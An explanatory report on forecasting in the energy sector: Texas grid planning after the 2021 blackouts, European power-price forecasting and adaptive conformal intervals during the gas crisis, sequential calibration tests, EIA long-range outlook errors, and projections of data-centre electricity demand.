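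For the next winter, ERCOT (2021) expected a peak of 62,001 MW, or 72,772 MW in its most extreme case. S&P Global (2021) pointed out that even the extreme case was below the estimated demand of February 2021. Actual demand passed the extreme case in December 2022, at about 74,500 MW, and reached about 80,500 MW in February 2025. ERCOT met both peaks without ordering power cuts, but this is weak evidence that planning had improved, because both cold spells were shorter or milder than the one in 2021 and the grid had gained new generation and batteries.

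The worst scenario in ERCOT's assessment for winter 2022–23 included the missing combination of high demand, outages like those of February 2021 and very low wind. It left the grid short by 9,000 MW or more, according to *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable*. However, ERCOT removed the outages of late February 2021 from the data behind its ordinary scenarios, and assumed in the worst one that better winter protection would reduce such outages. If plants are better protected, cold now causes fewer outages than it did, and the old data overstate the risk. Only another severe cold spell can show whether ERCOT assumed the right reduction.

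Since late 2023, ERCOT has published monthly outlooks with a simulated probability of an emergency for each hour of a peak day. An evaluator can apply the Brier score to these probabilities, but a forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would also score well until an emergency occurred.

NERC's first new rules, in force from April 2023, require generator owners to have cold-weather plans and inspect their freeze protection every year. FERC and NERC also recommended that owners tell the grid operator what percentage of each plant's capacity the operator can rely on in the forecast cold. Operators could check these percentages after every cold spell, which would build a record of outage forecasts much faster than waiting for another blackout.

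### Research on load in extreme weather

Recent studies try to improve load forecasts when there are few extreme days to learn from. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares the forecast period with segments of past data and gives more weight to the most similar ones. In extreme periods, its mean squared error was 22% lower than the best alternative's, or about 12% lower in root-mean-square error. A statistical detector labels the extreme periods. If it uses load as well as weather, the test selects cases by their outcome and can favour forecasts that are too high. The method also needs a relevant precedent, because on a day colder than any in the data, even the most similar past days are too mild.

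Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, measure how often load falls inside a 90% prediction interval. Their model's intervals contained the load about 90% of the time in both heatwaves and cold snaps, compared with 65% and 67% for an older type of neural network. The comparison is weak because the older model was designed to predict a single value rather than an interval. Wider intervals also contain the load more often, so these percentages should be read alongside the width of the intervals during the same events.

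Their data also include the Texas grid, where any study that covers February 2021 has to deal with the censored hours.

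## European power prices in the 2021–2022 gas crisis

Throughout the European gas crisis, an auction continued to set a power price for every hour of the next day. This gave forecasters a complete record, so they could score each prediction and adjust the next one. After the Texas blackouts, nobody could measure exactly how wrong the demand forecasts had been, because the power cuts hid how much electricity people would have used.

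German day-ahead prices averaged about €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before the crisis and about €200 during it, with peaks up to €800, according to *Multivariate Scenario Generation of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices using Normalizing Flows* (2023). That paper dates the crisis from 1 October 2021, and other studies from 1 September. Both dates are months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) reports that prices spiked in August 2022 and fell to more moderate levels by mid-2023.

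### Gas costs and the effect of wind

The auction price in each hour is roughly the running cost of the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand, which is often a gas plant. A gas plant that turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh it sells. Its fuel therefore costs €40 per MWh of electricity when gas costs €20 per MWh, and €200 when gas costs €100.

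If strong wind makes the gas plant unnecessary and a brown-coal plant with a running cost of €30 sets the price instead, the price falls by €10 when gas is cheap and by €170 when it is expensive. Sunshine at midday has the same effect. Expensive gas therefore makes prices more volatile as well as higher. Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that the range of German and Spanish prices was roughly ten times wider in 2022–2024 than before.

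For a model that predicts prices from demand, wind and solar output, this is a concept shift. Adding the gas price as an input only partly fixes the problem. The simplest linear model that El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) test in *Electricity Price Forecasting* adds up separate effects of gas, wind, solar output and other inputs. When gas becomes more expensive, the model raises its forecast by the same amount in windy and still weather. Its forecasts become too high in windy hours and too low in still ones until retraining changes the wind coefficient.

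*Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much each group of inputs contributed to two models' forecasts during 2020 and 2021. Around September 2021, the share from residual load (demand minus renewable output) fell and the share from gas, coal and oil prices rose. Because these are shares of a total, the effect of wind and solar output in euros may still have grown.

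### Errors before, during and after

El Mahtout and Ziel scored German price forecasts over three years, with settings chosen on pre-crisis data. The table gives mean absolute errors in euros per MWh.

| Model | 16 January to August 2021 | September 2021 to 15 January 2023 | 16 January 2023 to 15 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of neural networks with a linear part | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 |
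| Standard deep neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| Generalised additive model, updated daily | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 |
| Linear model with automatic choice of inputs | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |

Every model's error rose more than fourfold in the crisis, but this does not measure how much worse the models became, because the same mistake about the weather produces a larger price error when gas is expensive. In the example above, if a wind forecast is wrong and the gas plant has to run after all, the price error is €10 with cheap gas and €170 with expensive gas.

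Comparing models within a column avoids this problem. The combination's error was 9% lower than the standard neural network's before the crisis, 18% lower during it and 35% lower afterwards. Once prices had fallen, the standard network was also no longer more accurate than the linear model. Both trained on the latest year of data, which in January 2023 consisted entirely of crisis days. Some of the loss of accuracy may therefore have come after the crisis, when the models were still training on the earlier, higher prices.

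To make the periods comparable, price forecasters use a relative error, which is a model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast. Dividing each error by the price would not work, because German prices are often close to zero or negative. El Mahtout and Ziel's naive forecast uses the previous day's price for Tuesday to Friday and the price a week earlier for Saturday to Monday. The relative error is 1 minus the skill score against persistence.

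For January 2023 to January 2025, they report a mean absolute error of €11.55 for their most accurate German model and €10.79 for their best Spanish one. But the German model did better relative to the naive forecasts, because German prices were harder to predict by repeating earlier ones. Its error was 31.7% of the naive forecast's error, compared with 34.8% for the Spanish model.

Dividing by the naive forecast's error removes differences in scale and some of the difference in difficulty. But the naive forecast can become worse for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. If prices rise steadily by €10 a day, the naive forecast errs by €10 on four days of the week and by €70 on the other three, or €36 on average. A model that always repeats yesterday's price errs by €10, so its relative error is 28%, which looks excellent. A model may therefore have become worse even if its relative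 error stays constant through a crisis.

Pooling the errors also gives the crisis more weight than its share of days. The crisis made up 46% of the days in El Mahtout and Ziel's three-year test but 69% of the combination's total absolute error. Dividing that total by the naive forecast's pooled error doesn't change the crisis's share. Calculating a separate ratio for each period would keep the crisis from dominating the result, but the errors in euros still matter to a company that has to pay for them.

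### How much history to use

A price forecaster has to choose how many past days to train on. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* points out that a short training period contains fewer outdated gas prices but leaves the model's coefficients more uncertain. The choice was difficult even before the crisis, because the best length was known only afterwards. In tests covering 2017 to 2019, *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022) found that longer training periods made a simple model worse in Germany but not in every market.

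Serafin and Nitka used the same linear model throughout and varied only the days it was trained on. One version was trained on the latest 728 days. Another averaged six forecasts, three from windows of 56 to 112 days and three from windows of about two years. A third was trained on days from the last two years with similar prices, fuel costs and residual load, and averaged the forecasts from several sample sizes. The table shows root-mean-square errors for Germany, in euros per MWh.

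| Training days | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 728 days | 28.4 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.8 |
| Average of six windows | 23.8 | 43.8 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Similar days | 23.3 | 41.9 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Choosing similar days reduced the error by 17% in 2022 and by 23% in 2023, when a two-year window was still full of crisis prices. Averaging six windows achieved most of this gain without a search. The best sample was usually 100 days or fewer in volatile periods and 200 to 300 days in calmer ones, but a forecaster could not have known this in advance.

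Very short windows also fail. When El Mahtout and Ziel updated a neural network each day using only the newest day of data, its error was about €27, compared with €12.39 for the window they had chosen on earlier data. Another approach, used in *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices* (2022), is to detect a break in the data and discard everything before it. That paper's data end in 2020, so it does not show how the method would have performed in the gas crisis.

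Reducing forecast errors raised profits by a smaller percentage. Serafin and Nitka simulated a battery that uses price forecasts to buy electricity in the cheapest hour of a day and sell it in the most expensive. In Germany in 2022, the battery earned 5% more with the similar-days forecast than with the 728-day forecast, although the similar-days forecast's error was 17% lower. If a forecast is €50 too high in every hour, the battery still trades in nearly the same hours, so an outdated price level has little effect on its profit. The same error would matter much more to a company budgeting for its electricity bill.

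### Intervals from past errors

Many users need a range of likely prices. A 90% prediction interval should contain the price nine times in ten, and coverage is the share of prices that actually fall inside such intervals. Conformal prediction builds these intervals around any model's forecasts. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data, measures its absolute errors on another, and uses those errors to set the width of the intervals.

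Suppose there are 99 such errors and the 90th smallest is €12. The interval for a forecast of €50 then runs from €38 to €62. If the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest however poor the model is, although a poor model makes the interval wider.

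A shift breaks the guarantee because the new errors no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. If errors are normally distributed and suddenly become four times as large, roughly as they did in Germany, an interval built for 90% coverage contains only 32% of prices. Basing the interval on the latest 100 errors restores coverage slowly, to about 67% after 30 days of larger errors and 80% after 50 days.

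*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes earlier work that corrects for covariate shift by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This reweighting would not correct for a concept shift like the gas crisis.

### Adjusting the width after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which corrects the intervals using their own record of hits and misses. Let α* be the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and α the share of past errors that the forecaster currently leaves outside the interval. Each day has three steps:

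1. Set the width so that a share 1 − α of the past errors would fit inside the interval.
2. Observe the price, and set miss = 1 if it fell outside and miss = 0 if it fell inside.
3. Compute the value for the next day:

new α = α + γ(α* − miss)

The step size γ controls how quickly the intervals react. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so α stays level in the long run only if one interval in ten misses.

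A larger step size γ makes ACI react faster but also makes it less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α from 0.1 to −0.035. A negative α means the interval must cover more than 100% of past errors, which no finite interval can do, so ACI issues infinite intervals for eight days, until α is positive again. With γ = 0.005, it would take 23 consecutive misses for α to become negative.

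The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. When α is below zero, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α rises. When α is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α can move only by accumulating hits and misses, their balance is limited too. After T days from a starting value α₁,

|share of misses − α*| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

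For γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. This is about 50 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts and falls to 1 point after about 50 years.

The limit on excess misses alone is tighter, because they can only push α down from 0.1 to −0.005, which allows at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 more misses than expected. Even so, over the 122 days from September to December 2021, ACI could have missed 33 times instead of the expected 12, for 73% coverage, without violating the guarantee. If a calm summer had raised α to 0.2, the limit would have been 53 misses, or 57% coverage.

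Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of share prices. Without adaptation, the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so ten misses in a row just after a break would change the average by only 2 percentage points.

### When 90% coverage is worthless

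Dutot and colleagues use essentially the following example to explain why coverage is not enough. A forecaster could issue infinite intervals on nine days in ten and an empty one on the tenth. Coverage would be exactly 90%, but the intervals would give no information about prices.

ACI comes close to this with an unreasonably large step size. With γ = 10, a hit on the first day raises α from 0.1 to 1.1, so the second interval is empty and must miss. That miss lowers α to −7.9, and the next eight intervals are infinite. The limit in the guarantee is then 1.09/T, far tighter than the 181/T for the sensible step size. Larger steps give a tighter limit because the formula doesn't include interval width.

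Coverage therefore has to be read together with width, and the pinball score combines them. If the ends of a 90% interval are forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles, their pinball scores add up to

0.05 × width + distance by which the price falls outside

An interval €40 wide scores 2 if it contains the price and 32 if the price is €30 above its upper end. An interval €200 wide scores 10 if it contains the price, and an infinitely wide interval has an infinite score.

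Average coverage over calm and turbulent periods can also mislead. The French test described below has 609 days before September 2021 and 122 days after. If a method's 90% intervals covered 95% of prices in the first period and 65% in the second, overall coverage would be 90%, exactly on target. But a company relying on them would have had intervals that were too wide when little was at stake and too narrow in the crisis. An evaluator should report coverage and width separately for each period, and treat the first weeks after a break as their own period, although they provide little data. With 30 independent days, coverage has a standard error of 5.5 points, so one month cannot reliably distinguish 80% from 90%.

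### Adaptive intervals for French prices

In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) applied adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to French power prices in 2019. For each hour of the day, they fitted a random forest on half of the latest three years of data and used the other half to measure its errors. Without adaptation, the intervals contained more than the intended 90% of prices, because prices in 2019 had few peaks. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 narrowed the intervals and kept correct coverage. Because the year was calm, the test did not show whether ACI can handle a crisis.

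Zaffran and colleagues used the median to summarize interval width, since one infinite interval makes the mean infinite. But a method could issue infinite intervals on 40% of days and still have a small median width, so the share of infinite intervals should be reported with the median.

To avoid choosing γ, they also proposed AgACI, which runs ACI with many step sizes and combines the results. It uses Bernstein online aggregation to weight the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately by their past pinball scores. On the 2019 prices, its coverage was slightly too high and its intervals were slightly wider than those of ACI with a well-chosen γ. They left open whether AgACI keeps ACI's long-run guarantee. In simulations, simply using whichever γ had done best so far covered too few outcomes.

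Dutot and colleagues extended the test to 2020 and 2021, for five hours of the day. They started with five methods that forecast quantiles directly. Before September 2021, only a quantile random forest and a quantile version of the generalised additive model reached their target coverage, and afterwards none of the five did. Regular retraining had widened the intervals, but not enough to reach the target.

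The team looked most closely at two models, a linear one and the random forest. Ordinary conformal prediction did not bring either model's coverage to the target in either period. One reason is that the method trains on the older half of the data and measures errors on the newer half, so with four years of data, training ends two years before the day being forecast. The team therefore retrained the model before each day on which it measured an error, so that each was a true day-ahead error. This brought coverage to the target before September 2021 and closed much of the linear model's gap afterwards. AgACI improved coverage further in the crisis, but coverage remained below the target.

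The best results came from applying AgACI to every model and several training windows, then combining all the intervals. At high coverage levels, the combination gave more weight to random forests for the lower end of the interval and to the additive model for the upper end, which makes sense because trees cannot forecast prices above those in their training data. From about October 2021 the weights became almost equal, since every model was doing badly. The data end in December 2021, eight months before prices peaked.

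Some newer methods are designed for correct coverage on selected occasions instead of on average. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) reuses the French predictions for 2019 and issues an interval only if the previous price was at most €20. Selecting occasions by information available beforehand is a sound way to study a regime, but these data also predate the crisis.

### Checking calibration every day

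A company that relies on price intervals will want to know soon after they stop being reliable. Running an ordinary statistical test every morning makes false alarms more likely, because such tests assume that the sample size was fixed in advance. If a simple test has a 5% risk of a false alarm when run once, running it ten times as the data accumulate raises the risk to about 19%, and further checks raise it more.

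Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this with e-values, which work like a bet against the forecaster. Suppose a sceptic starts with €1 and bets each day that the price will be above the forecast median. Each win multiplies the sceptic's capital by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, wins and losses are equally likely, so the expected capital stays at €1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches €100 is then at most 1%, however often anyone checks, so reaching €100 is strong evidence of miscalibration.

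The actual test bets on the whole probability integral transform, which is the position of each outcome within its forecast distribution. Each day it fits a curve to all past positions and uses the curve's height at the new position as the multiplier. The test can therefore detect forecast distributions that are too narrow as well as ones that are biased.

This also catches errors that cancel out. If prices are above the forecasts for six months and below them for the next six, a histogram for the whole year can look flat, even though the capital may have passed €100 by the spring. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) found that one family of inflation models was overconfident mainly during upheavals, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the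 full sample often missed such failures. Simple models that extrapolate from past inflation were generally well calibrated.

Detection can still be slow. If a break puts 80% of prices above the forecast median, the simple bet above takes about 25 days to turn €1 into €100. But a sceptic who estimates that share from all past days, including 600 calm ones, would adjust the bet so slowly that detection would typically take about five months. One remedy is to divide the €1 equally among 24 bets that start in successive months, which keeps the 1% limit for the total. The bet that starts at the break then has to grow 2,400-fold to reach €100, which takes about 42 days at the same rate.

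*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) notes that falling capital can mean either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of error has changed. To identify the type of error, the forecaster still needs a histogram for the period in question. The test also does not measure sharpness.

A more serious gap for a price crisis is that the test can omit outcomes outside the entire forecast distribution. A random forest cannot extrapolate, so a record price has position 1 in its forecast. Arnold and colleagues leave out positions of exactly 0 or 1 because these values can make the bet infinite or permanently reduce the capital to zero. They reason that if such outcomes are frequent, the forecasts are obviously miscalibrated and no test is necessary. But an automatic monitor would skip the worst failures unless it also counted these outcomes, as Grob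 and colleagues do.

Finally, a break may affect only some conditions. In the gas example, prices changed greatly in still hours and hardly at all in windy ones, so averaging over all hours makes the break harder to detect. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) addresses this by monitoring both the mean of the largest errors and the spread of all errors, giving recent values more weight. The method is designed for settings where checking outcomes is expensive, and the paper includes a British electricity-price case. Day-ahead prices arrive every day without that expense, so a price forecaster can run separate calibration tests for hours forecast to be still and hours forecast to be windy.

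## Long-range energy outlooks and data-centre demand

A price forecaster gets at least 24 new outcomes a day, but someone who projects electricity demand ten years ahead waits ten years for the first one. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistical agency, has an unusually long record of such projections. Its Annual Energy Outlook projects the country's energy production, consumption and prices for decades ahead, and EIA publishes retrospective reviews that compare past projections with what happened.

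### Errors by quantity and horizon

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares editions since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. The average error in the table is the mean absolute percentage error over all horizons. Each of the last three columns gives the standard deviation of the percentage errors at one horizon. Horizons are counted from the first year an edition projects, normally the year before its publication. The wind and solar figures start with the 2007 edition.

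| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | Spread, 1 year | Spread, 5 years | Spread, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 15.0% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
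| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Total consumption is much easier to project than prices because people keep cars, appliances and factory equipment for many years. The projected price of gas for power plants was wrong by 47% on average.

The spread columns show how much the errors differ from one another, not how large they are. That is why solar power seems to become more predictable further ahead. Only two solar projections can be checked at a horizon of 14 years, and they underestimated the country's solar generation by 97.4% and 97.2%. Because these errors are almost equal, their spread is only 0.2%, the smallest of any quantity at that horizon.

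Percentage errors are also misleading when the outcome is close to zero. Projections of net petroleum imports have an average error of 488%, mainly because the United States went from a large importer to a small net exporter. A projection of 1 million barrels a day is 900% too high if the outcome is 0.1 million, but the same error of 0.9 million barrels a day would be 9% if the outcome were 10 million.

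EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* reported average errors of 6.8% for total energy consumption and 8.5% for carbon dioxide emissions. By 2022 these had risen to 9.2% and 14.6%. The increase does not prove that newer editions are worse, because each review adds outcomes for old editions at ever longer horizons, where errors are larger.

### Shale gas, cheap solar and flat demand

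The 2007 edition's projections for 2021 show how the largest errors fit together. The figures are in terawatt-hours (TWh).

| | Projected in 2007 | Actual in 2021 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 4,580 | 3,795 | +21% |
| Coal generation | 2,554 | 899 | +184% |
| Wind generation | 51 | 380 | −86% |
| Solar generation | 3.5 | 164 | −98% |

After growing steadily for decades, electricity sales were only 1% higher in 2021 than in 2007. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the slow growth in energy use to new efficiency rules, weaker economic growth after the 2008 financial crisis, and a shift towards activities that need less energy. From about 2008, longer horizontal wells and better fracturing techniques made shale gas much cheaper, and gas plants took over from coal plants. Wind and solar power grew faster than projected because their costs fell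 and Congress repeatedly extended their tax credits.

Generation has to match demand, so an error in the projection for one source of power forces errors in others. The 2007 edition overestimated coal power in 2021 by 1,655 TWh. Demand was 785 TWh lower than projected, and wind and solar produced 489 TWh more. These two differences account for about three quarters of the coal error. Counting electricity sales, coal, wind and solar as four separate failures would exaggerate how many things went wrong.

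### Projections and forecasts

EIA has long said that its outlook does not predict the future. The 2008 edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* describes the projections as "business-as-usual trend projections" under current laws and known technology. The main case assumes that no new energy laws pass and that tax credits expire on schedule. *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* makes the point more strongly by renaming this case from the "Reference case" to the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warning readers not to regard it as the most likely one.

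On this reading, an evaluator can't count it as an error when Congress extends a tax credit and more solar panels are installed as a result. The evaluator can still test the conditional claim that, given these laws, this economic growth and these oil prices, energy use would develop as projected. The cleanest test is to rerun the old model with the laws, growth and prices that actually occurred, as New York's grid operator did with actual weather during the pandemic. EIA's model is now open source, so outsiders could do this for recent editions. An easier test is to wait, see which laws applied, and score the published case whose assumptions came closest to them. The 2026 edition allows this for some policies because it includes cases without the 2024 limits on power-plant and vehicle emissions. This test is fair only if the evaluator chooses the case by its assumptions rather than by how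 well its projections turned out.

Changes in the law explain only some of the errors, because they did not cause the shale boom or most of the fall in the cost of solar panels. The 2016 edition is a useful check because its reference case assumed the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on power-plant emissions that never took effect. That assumption should, if anything, have made the coal projection too low, but the edition projected 50% more coal power for 2021 than plants generated.

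A company deciding whether to build a power plant also needs to know what will probably happen, including changes in the law. New laws have usually reduced the energy needed per dollar of output, and 96% of EIA's projections of that ratio were too high. EIA itself gives this explanation for the error, but a reader who treats its projections as forecasts will overestimate the ratio nearly every time.

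### Turning old errors into probabilities

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, treated the reference case as a forecast and used its past errors to put a probability distribution around it. For each horizon, they collected the errors of earlier editions:

ε = (projection − outcome) / outcome

An error that recurs would turn a new projection into

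outcome = projection / (1 + ε)

Their most successful method assumes that ε is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation as past errors. For example, the standard deviation of ten-year errors in electricity sales is 8.6%. If EIA projects sales of 4,000 TWh ten years ahead, the 80% interval allows for errors of ±11% and runs from about 3,600 to 4,500 TWh. For prices, they used the logarithm of the projection divided by the outcome, because a price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. The 2022 review found a standard deviation of 0.66 for gas prices at ten years, which gives an 80% interval from the projection divided by 2.3 to the projection multiplied by 2.3.

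Kaack and colleagues compared this method, a normal distribution based on past errors, with three others: the raw distribution of past errors, the same distribution shifted so that its median is zero, and a normal distribution based on how much the quantity had changed over periods of the same length. They built the distributions from data up to 2002 and tested them on editions from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009, for 18 quantities. They scored each method by its CRPS, averaged over horizons of two to nine years. The normal distribution based on past errors was best for nine quantities, and the one based on historical changes was best for three.

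EIA's published scenarios did much worse. On average, the outcome fell between the lowest and highest scenarios only 14% of the time. The normal distribution of past errors had a significantly better CRPS than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. This comparison is somewhat unfair to EIA, which changes one or a few assumptions at a time in each scenario and never claimed that the range had a particular probability. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tested a more generous interpretation, treating the distance to the furthest scenario as one standard deviation of a normal distribution. The best method based on past data still did clearly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. Readers who take the scenarios as a range of likely outcomes are making a mistake, much like readers of the Texas winter scenarios.

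In the same test, correcting for bias by shifting the projection by its median past error made it worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. Editions from the mid-1990s projected too little growth in electricity sales, so a forecaster who corrected for that error would have raised later projections that were already too high. Repeating the latest value beat EIA's projection for 10 of the 18 quantities, but this method did unusually well in the test years because so many trends flattened.

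Setting the mean error to zero works tolerably when errors fall on both sides of zero, as they did for electricity sales, but it can produce misleading intervals when errors fall mostly on one side. Although solar power was not among the 18 quantities, applying the method to solar projections 14 years ahead would combine a mean of zero with a spread of 0.2% and give a far too narrow interval around a projection that was 97% too low.

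### Nineteen errors from 28 years

The editions from 1994 to 2012 each contain a projection ten years ahead that an evaluator can now check. In EIA's tables, the errors for electricity sales, in percent and in order of publication, are:

−7.6, −8.4, −8.1, −2.0, −1.3, 0.3, 7.3, 10.5, 13.4, 15.5, 15.0, 17.1, 15.4, 14.6, 12.6, 4.8, 7.7, 7.0, 4.0

These are 19 errors, but the sign changes only once. Two consecutive editions share nine of the ten years they look ahead, so the 2008 recession, for instance, affected every ten-year projection that started before it and ended after it. Suppose that each year brings an independent surprise of typical size, and that a ten-year error is the sum of ten surprises. The errors of editions k years apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/10. For n errors at a horizon of h years, the variance of their average is larger than for independent errors by the factor

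1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)(1 − k/h), summed over k from 1 to h − 1

With n = 19 and h = 10, the factor is 8.3. An evaluator therefore learns as much about the average error from these 19 errors as from 19/8.3 = 2.3 independent ones. This is consistent with a simpler count, since the 19 projections together cover only 28 years, or fewer than three separate decades.

There are too few independent outcomes to show that ten-year intervals are calibrated. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals really contain only half of all outcomes. They would still contain three independent outcomes in a row one time in eight, and well-calibrated intervals would do so only about half the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 15 independent outcomes, or 150 years of ten-year forecasts.

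The electricity errors show how badly a short record can mislead. At the end of 2007, a forecaster with only these editions would have had five ten-year errors, all between −8.4% and −1.3%. None of the next 14 errors fell in that range. A normal distribution centred on zero with the same spread as the first five errors would have had an 80% interval of about ±4.5%, which would have contained only two of the 14 later errors.

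Kaack and colleagues had a longer record, beginning with the 1982 edition, but their test has the same problem. At a nine-year horizon, they had only five test outcomes per quantity, from overlapping periods. Their significance test treated these outcomes as independent, so it overstates how confident they could be. Testing 18 quantities does not make up for this, because a recession lowers electricity sales, oil use and coal use together. Their finding that the scenarios were too narrow is still convincing because coverage was only 14%, but their ranking of the four statistical methods is much less certain.

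### How much electricity will data centres use?

Data-centre demand is now the main uncertainty in many electricity forecasts, and it has a much shorter record than EIA's outlooks. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). They used about 485 TWh in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026), so the projection implies growth of nearly 16% a year.

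EIA projects that US data-centre servers will use 818 TWh in 2050 if the number of AI servers keeps growing exponentially until then. That is 84% more than in its baseline, which works out at about 445 TWh. Neither figure includes power for cooling. EIA published no matching case with slower server growth, so the two figures are not a range around a central estimate.

Other US projections are far higher. In its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, including cooling. EIA's baseline reaches a similar level about two decades later.

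Utilities and grid operators forecast peak demand rather than annual energy. In January 2025 the grid operator PJM expected its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for about 30 GW. In November 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies added up planners' forecasts for the United States and found 166 GW of growth in five years, about 90 GW of it from data centres. If those 90 GW ran at 65% of capacity on average, they would use about 510 TWh a year. That is nearly the increase the IEA projects for the entire world, so the two forecasts can hardly both be right. Grid Strategies thought 65 GW of data-centre growth more plausible, based on market analysts' estimates.

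### Earlier data-centre projections

Past projections of data-centre electricity use have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country's data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. Lawrence Berkeley's 2016 report estimated that they still used only about 70 TWh in 2014, because operators had moved work to larger and more efficient facilities. The same report projected 73 TWh for 2020, 4% more than in 2014. According to the laboratory's 2024 report, use rose by about 31% between 2014 and 2018, and reached 176 TWh in 2023 as AI servers spread. Both projections assumed that the conditions of their time would continue, much as EIA's did for electricity sales.

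The IEA's recent projections have done better so far, though over short horizons. Early in 2024 it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, including about 160 TWh for mining. If data-centre use grows by 16% in 2026, it will reach about 560 TWh, and adding the projected mining use gives 720 TWh. This is within the range, but the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data-centre use would grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate would have given 476 TWh in 2025, close to the estimate of 485 TWh.

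The outcomes are also estimates, since no agency meters all data centres. Lawrence Berkeley's figure for 2014 was 70 TWh in its 2016 report but 58 TWh in its 2024 report. This 17% revision is larger than many of the forecast errors in EIA's reviews, so an evaluator should compare growth within one report instead of mixing totals from two.

There are too few past projections of data-centre demand to build error intervals like those of Kaack and colleagues. Their method based on historical changes needs only past demand and can give a rough range. US data-centre demand grew by about 4% from 2010 to 2014 and by about 130% from 2018 to 2023. Applying those rates to global demand of 485 TWh gives a range of about 500 to 1,100 TWh for 2030. The IEA's figure is near the top of that range, so it implies growth close to that of the recent boom.

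### Counting the same data centre several times

Utilities base much of their forecasts on requests for grid connections, so the same project can appear in several forecasts. A developer planning a single 300 MW data centre may apply to four utilities to see which can connect it first. If each utility adds the project to its forecast, the national total rises by 1,200 MW. Applying costs the developer little compared with a delay, and utilities often can't see one another's applications. Other requests come from speculators who have land but no customer. Even a finished data centre may draw less power than its owner requested.

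Two cases suggest that the excess is large. In 2025 Ohio regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of that 17 GW may have been genuine projects that moved to another state, so the drop is an upper limit on duplicate and speculative requests. In Texas, utilities' figures implied that peak demand would reach about 218 GW in 2031, compared with a record at the time of 85.5 GW. The grid operator, ERCOT, cut this forecast to about 145 GW, partly because data centres already connected had used only about half of the power they had requested.

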